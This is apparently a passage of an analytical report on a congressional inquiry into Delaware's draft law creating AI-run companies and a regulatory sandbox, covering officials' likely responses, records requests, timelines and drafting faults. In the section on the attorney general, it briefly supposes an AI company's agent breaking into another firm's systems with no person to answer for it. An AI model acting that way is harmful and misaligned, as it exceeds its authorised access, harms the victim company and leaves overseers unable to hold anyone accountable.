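Meyer had a good reason to ask for more time whether or not he needed it. An eight-week extension would have moved the deadline past January 3, when Comer's inquiry would lapse unless the next chairman reopened it. Comer could have refused the extension, but he had no quick way to make Delaware's officials answer sooner.

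If Comer made no public complaint after the deadline, that would be only slight evidence that Delaware had satisfied him. He had publicized his letter with a press release, and Targeted News Service was distributing its text by October 30. He would have had some reason to publicize a flat refusal to cooperate too, but less to gain from doing so after the election, with two months left as chairman and several larger investigations to finish.

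Requesting Meyer's reply from the governor's office under Delaware's Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would be a more direct way to find out. The office normally has fifteen business days to respond. The committee does not have to release the reply on request, because Congress is exempt from the federal FOIA. The state might try to withhold internal legal advice or papers connected with a possible lawsuit, but it would have a much weaker case for withholding a letter it had already sent to the committee.

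### The Secretary of State

Comer addressed his letter only to Meyer, so Patibanda-Sanchez could properly leave the formal reply to Meyer. Her department would still have to supply much of the reply's content, and it had already declined to answer WHYY's questions about Norm Ai.

Patibanda-Sanchez's earlier arguments would make it awkward for her to object to the inquiry itself. In their July article, she and Nay called "democratically determined law" the ultimate source of AI alignment, meaning that laws turn human goals and values into directives an AI system can follow. They also said Delaware could govern AI agents where the technology "can be observed, tested, and held to account."

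They wrote this three months before the letter and were making a case for Delaware's law. But Congress also makes law democratically, and asking how a state designed its program is a fairly ordinary way to hold the state to account. She could more easily argue that Congress should wait for the test's results before it legislates. That would be reasonable, but it would not explain why Comer should wait to learn who helped design the test.

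### The attorney general

In the two weeks after the letter, the state's Department of Justice, which Jennings runs, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. This was the most notable action a Delaware official took on AI in that period, but it had no apparent connection to the letter. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the subpoena on November 2. Hugging Face hosts AI models for developers. The department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier.

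Jennings's department did not present the subpoena as an answer to Comer, and it would be a mistake to treat it as one. It is relevant to his suspicion that Delaware is too friendly to powerful AI firms, since a state that wanted only to please them would be unlikely to investigate the most famous one. But the Secretary of State, who promotes the AIC, does not control the attorney general's investigations, so the state government could be too friendly to AI firms and still investigate one.

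A similar investigation could be harder if the company were run by AI agents. OpenAI has executives who can explain what happened and engineers who can find the records. If an AIC's agent broke into another company's systems, Jennings could subpoena the AIC or its owner, but there might be no person who made the decision or could explain it.

Jennings may have had a professional reason to say little about Comer's letter. Her department usually acts as the state's lawyer, so it may have been advising Meyer on how to respond, and lawyers seldom discuss a client's ongoing dispute. If so, the department would be in a slightly uncomfortable position, because Owen Lefkon of the attorney general's office sits on the subcommittee that produced the draft bill, and the department could be advising on a request that covers its own papers.

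### The legislators

Krista Griffith, who chairs the Delaware AI Commission, said when Meyer signed the resolution in July 2025 that the state had a responsibility to ensure that AI is developed in ways that are "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to all communities," according to Delaware News. State Senator Stephanie Hansen, another member of the commission, said the framework would put Delaware "ahead of other states."

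Neither was replying to Comer, who wrote fifteen months later, but the two remarks show a tension that any reply from the legislature would have to address. A state that wants to be first has a reason to move quickly and talk privately with companies that might otherwise go elsewhere, but to be transparent it has to tell the public about those talks, even if some companies would then prefer not to have them.

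The letter was most awkward for Brian Pettyjohn, the Republican whip in the state Senate. He sponsored the resolution and sits on the Sandbox Subcommittee, so agreeing with Comer that the process lacked transparency would mean criticizing work he took part in. Defending it would mean siding with a Democratic governor against a Republican chairman just before an election. Cyndie Romer, a Democrat who also sponsored the resolution and sits on the subcommittee, did not have this conflict.

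Delaware officials are not known to have split publicly over the inquiry, but this is only weak evidence that they agreed. Legislators were out of session and campaigning, so a member with doubts about the AIC could wait until January. Republican leaders who had never worked on the plan would then be freer than Pettyjohn to take up Comer's criticisms.

Comer asked Governor Meyer for documents, but Meyer does not control the email accounts of the legislators Griffith, Romer and Pettyjohn. Delaware FOIA also exempts emails that legislators send or receive. Meyer could therefore hand over everything his administration had and still leave out messages in which a company tried to persuade a legislator on the subcommittee. Comer would have to ask the legislators for those messages, and they would have an even stronger claim than the governor that Congress should not interfere in how a state writes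 its laws.

### Callahan and the people outside government

Patrick Callahan, who chairs a Delaware AI Commission subcommittee, would be a useful witness on transparency because he could explain which decisions the subcommittee made in public meetings and which ideas the Secretary's group had already worked out. He would be less useful on industry influence if the companies had dealt mainly with the Secretary's department.

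John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, and John Nay of Norm Ai are private individuals, and a letter to the governor did not oblige either of them to say anything. Lawyers generally have to keep a client's information confidential, so if Zeberkiewicz drafted the bill for a client, he would need that client's permission to reveal who had asked for a particular clause. It is not publicly clear whether he had a client or volunteered.

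Nay has fewer professional constraints but a stronger commercial interest. In July, Norm Ai benefited from being known as Delaware's partner. Once a congressional committee was asking about industry involvement, any new statement about the partnership could lead to more questions. But if the company had no part in writing the bill, it could have helped itself and the state by saying so.

### Comer's points that still need an answer

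The confirmed statement from Meyer's office answered none of Comer's points. They would need quite different kinds of answers, from different people.

| Comer's point | What would answer it | Who could best provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners could escape liability | A reason for the extra protection for owners, and a proposed capital minimum | Secretary of State and the bill's drafters |
| Powerful AI firms would benefit | A list of the firms that met officials, and what they asked for | Governor and Secretary of State |
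| Hidden interests sought anti-competitive rules | The drafting group's papers and any agreement with Norm Ai | Secretary of State |
| The process lacked transparency | An account of which work took place outside public meetings | Delaware AI Commission and Secretary of State |
| Safety assessments | The assessments, or a statement that nobody wrote any | Secretary of State and the Sandbox Subcommittee |

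Delaware could answer the point about liability without releasing any documents, since the point is mostly a policy argument. But officials would need to do more than repeat that they do not intend to shield anyone, because the dispute is about the draft's effects.

The points about influence are different because an official's assurance would settle little. If Patibanda-Sanchez said that no company had shaped the bill, Comer could fairly ask to see the emails. If the emails showed that a company had suggested a clause, Delaware could still defend the clause on its merits, since legislators everywhere take suggestions from businesses, but it would have more trouble defending its choice not to disclose the suggestion.

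The point about safety assessments is the quickest to address, because the officials who worked on the plan should already know whether any exist. If none existed, the state still had time to commission one before legislators voted on the bill.

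## Whether the inquiry changed the plan

The AIC plan is not known to have changed after Comer's letter of October 26. The latest dated account is Quinn's explainer of November 19, published ten days after the letter's deadline. She described a draft that no legislator had introduced and that still contained the exemption from Delaware FOIA, and she linked to the June text. Her account is some evidence that the plan did not change in the first three and a half weeks after the letter, but there is almost no evidence about the next two and a half weeks.

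| | Before October 26 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Legislators would consider the bill in 2027, probably from January | Nobody had introduced it by November 19, and no pause or new date is known |
| Transparency | The draft was online, but the state had published no agreement with Norm Ai | No new release is known |
| Design | The draft of June 2 | No later draft is known |

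### Timeline

The bill would probably still have been an unintroduced draft on November 19 even if Comer had never written. Quinn's report fits the timetable Romer gave Spotlight Delaware in June. It would also fit a private decision in November to hold the bill back, which would look the same until January.

Under the state constitution, the General Assembly convenes on the second Tuesday of January, which is January 12 in 2027, but legislators can file bills before then. An AIC bill filed in December would suggest that its sponsors were not worried about attention from Congress. Early filings get little press, so one could already have been filed without being noticed.

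Officials never promised a date for a vote, so a delay would be hard to recognize. If a sponsor introduced the bill on March 16, that would be nine weeks later than the January start WHYY reported, but still consistent with what Romer said. The first draft was about five months overdue, more than twice as long, so a slip of a few weeks would be normal for this project.

The end of June 2027 will be a better test. If legislators have not voted on the bill by then, it will normally wait until January 2028. It would remain pending because the new General Assembly sits for two years. Legislators who had become nervous about the AIC could therefore delay the bill for six months without announcing anything or voting against it.

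The inquiry could also stop the bill by changing a few votes. The bill needs three-fifths of each chamber, so nine of the 21 senators or 17 of the 41 representatives could block it by voting no or staying away. If Comer worried nine senators enough to do so, the bill would fail even if he had not persuaded Meyer or Patibanda-Sanchez. People outside the chamber might not know this until the vote.

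### Transparency

Officials could have become more open without waiting for the legislature, and local press coverage gave them a public reason to do so. Delaware Public Media reported on the inquiry on October 30, four days after the letter, in *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

Officials are not known to have released an agreement by early December, which is modest evidence that the inquiry had not made them more open. This is stronger evidence than the lack of a new bill, since publishing a two-page agreement takes much less work than rewriting a law. But a state agency could have posted the agreement on an obscure page without reporters noticing, and there may be no written agreement to publish.

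The inquiry may have made officials more guarded for a while. Lawyers handling a document request usually want to review the files before anyone publishes part of them. If the state listed four meetings with technology companies and its emails later showed seven, the incomplete list would look worse than no list. This concern would explain a few weeks of silence, but it would hardly justify several months.

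#### Meetings and minutes

Under the Delaware Code, the chair of the Delaware AI Commission, currently Griffith, is responsible for setting its meetings and supervising its notices, agendas and minutes. The commission meets quarterly, so it would normally have met at least once between October and December 2026. What members said about the AIC at any such meeting is not publicly known. Public bodies often approve minutes at their next meeting, which in this case could be in early 2027.

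Comer might not find answers to his main questions in those minutes anyway. As of August 2026, the Delaware AI Commission's list of Sandbox Subcommittee members did not include Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter. It also identified nobody as working for Norm Ai or the Department of State, although the department would run the sandbox. The list gave no employer or office for six of the fifteen members.

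An outside lawyer can properly draft a bill without joining the subcommittee, so even a full set of subcommittee minutes could leave out the most important conversations.

#### Public records and public comment

No release of AIC records under Delaware FOIA is known to have followed the letter, but that means very little so far. If a reporter had requested emails on October 27, the state's first response would have been due around November 19, and it could have been a request for more time. Records requested in late October might not arrive until the new year.

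There is also no known public comment period on the draft. The public might not get to comment after the bill passes either, because the Delaware General Assembly draft exempts the sandbox committee's rules from the state's Administrative Procedures Act. That act normally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before adopting them. Under the draft, the committee could decide which accidents a company must report, or add new grounds for suspending one, without consulting anybody outside government. The Secretary could adopt emergency rules on her own for 60 days.

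Hearings on the bill would therefore be the public's main chance to comment. This is at odds with Callahan's early promise to involve the public. Legislators could fix it by deleting the exemption for rules, which would put little burden on Delaware and partly address Comer's complaint about transparency. However, it would not reveal who had influenced the plan before he wrote.

### Design

The June 2 text is still the only known version of the bill. The liability shield, the Secretary's power to set minimum capital, the ten votes on the sandbox committee, the ban on banking and the 36-month expiry remain as they were before the letter.

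Officials could have started to redesign the AIC without the public seeing any sign of it by December. The June draft came more than five months after the Delaware AI Commission's report of December 2025. Changing one section is much faster than writing 36 pages, but the Secretary, a sponsor and the drafters would probably all have to agree, and their six weeks included an election and Thanksgiving.

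The silence should change a reader's estimate very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader first thought there was a 30 percent chance that the inquiry would lead officials to revise the design, and only a 10 percent chance that any revision would become public by early December. Seeing no revision by then should lower the first estimate to about 28 percent.

The introduced bill will be far more informative. If the same reader expects 80 percent of such revisions to appear in the bill, and the bill matches the June draft, the reader's estimate should fall to about 8 percent.

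The opposite mistake would be to credit Comer with every difference between the two texts. The next version needs a new heading, because the 153rd General Assembly is over, and it needs a sponsor. The June draft also has faults that a careful lawyer would query whoever was investigating:

- It calls the new entity an "artificially intelligent company" in one place.
- It gives waivers to the applicant, which would own the AIC, and does not clearly extend them to the AIC that would do the business.
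- It classifies an AIC as a partnership for state tax, although an AIC can have only one owner.

Because of the second fault, a regulator could argue that an AIC was operating illegally if it needed a license to arrange freight and only its owner had a waiver. Drafters would want to fix that before any company applied. The correction would look like a significant change to the waiver rules, but Congress would not have prompted it.

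### The question of cause

Comer repeated several earlier criticisms. The Next Web had objected to the Secretary's partnership with Norm Ai in July, and legal scholars had questioned the liability terms in WHYY's article four weeks before the letter. If officials now publish an agreement with Norm Ai or tighten the shield, they could be responding to Comer or to any of these earlier critics.

Some changes would point to Comer more than others.

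| Change | Other likely causes | How far it would point to Comer |
|---|---|---|
| New heading, sponsor and corrections | The new session and ordinary legal review | Not at all |
| Compulsory insurance or a fixed capital minimum | Scholars' criticism of the liability terms | Slightly |
| Publication of an agreement with Norm Ai | The Next Web's criticism and WHYY's questions | Somewhat, if it came soon after the letter |
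| A narrower FOIA exemption | Quinn's article in November | Somewhat |
| Limits on AICs operating outside Delaware | Doubts about whether other states would respect the shield | Fairly strongly |
| Permission to share sandbox records with Congress | None known | Strongly |

The limits on operating outside Delaware would matter because the draft lets the sandbox committee make agreements with federal, foreign and other states' regulators that could allow AICs to operate elsewhere during the test. This clause has attracted little attention. Such agreements would bring the experiment closer to the people Comer could most easily claim to represent. If the drafters removed the clause after his letter, it would be reasonable to suspect that he was the reason.

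The officials' explanations would help but would need checking. Democrats in Delaware would probably rather credit local critics than a Republican chairman in Washington. Comer has the opposite incentive and could claim credit for any improvement. An early November email in which an official proposed a change and mentioned the letter would be much better evidence than either side's press release.

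The date on a revised draft would also help show whether the inquiry changed the plan. Each page of the June version carries a drafting date and time, June 2 at 6:40 p.m. If a revised version were dated August or September, Comer's letter could not have caused the changes, though earlier private contact with his staff could have. A November date would be less decisive, because the drafters might have agreed on the changes in July and typed them up later. Showing that the letter mattered would require comparing a version from shortly before October 26 with one from shortly after.

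The commission's thin December 2025 report on the sandbox is another reason for caution about crediting the inquiry with changes. Legislators who remember that report might push for a fuller account in the commission's next annual report, due by December 31. A fuller account would be the first real improvement in transparency since the letter, but the commission would have had good reason to write one even without the letter.

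The timing also makes it less likely that the inquiry changed the plan. Comer's inquiry is due to lapse nine days before the General Assembly meets, so officials who wanted to avoid a fight could wait for it to end.

The effect of his warning about federal legislation could last longer. If members of either party in Congress took up the idea of restricting state AI initiatives, Delaware's legislators might hesitate to create a kind of company that federal law could soon override. Or they might hurry, hoping that Congress would be reluctant to abolish companies that already existed. Because the inquiry could delay the bill or speed it up, a change in pace alone would not show which effect it had.
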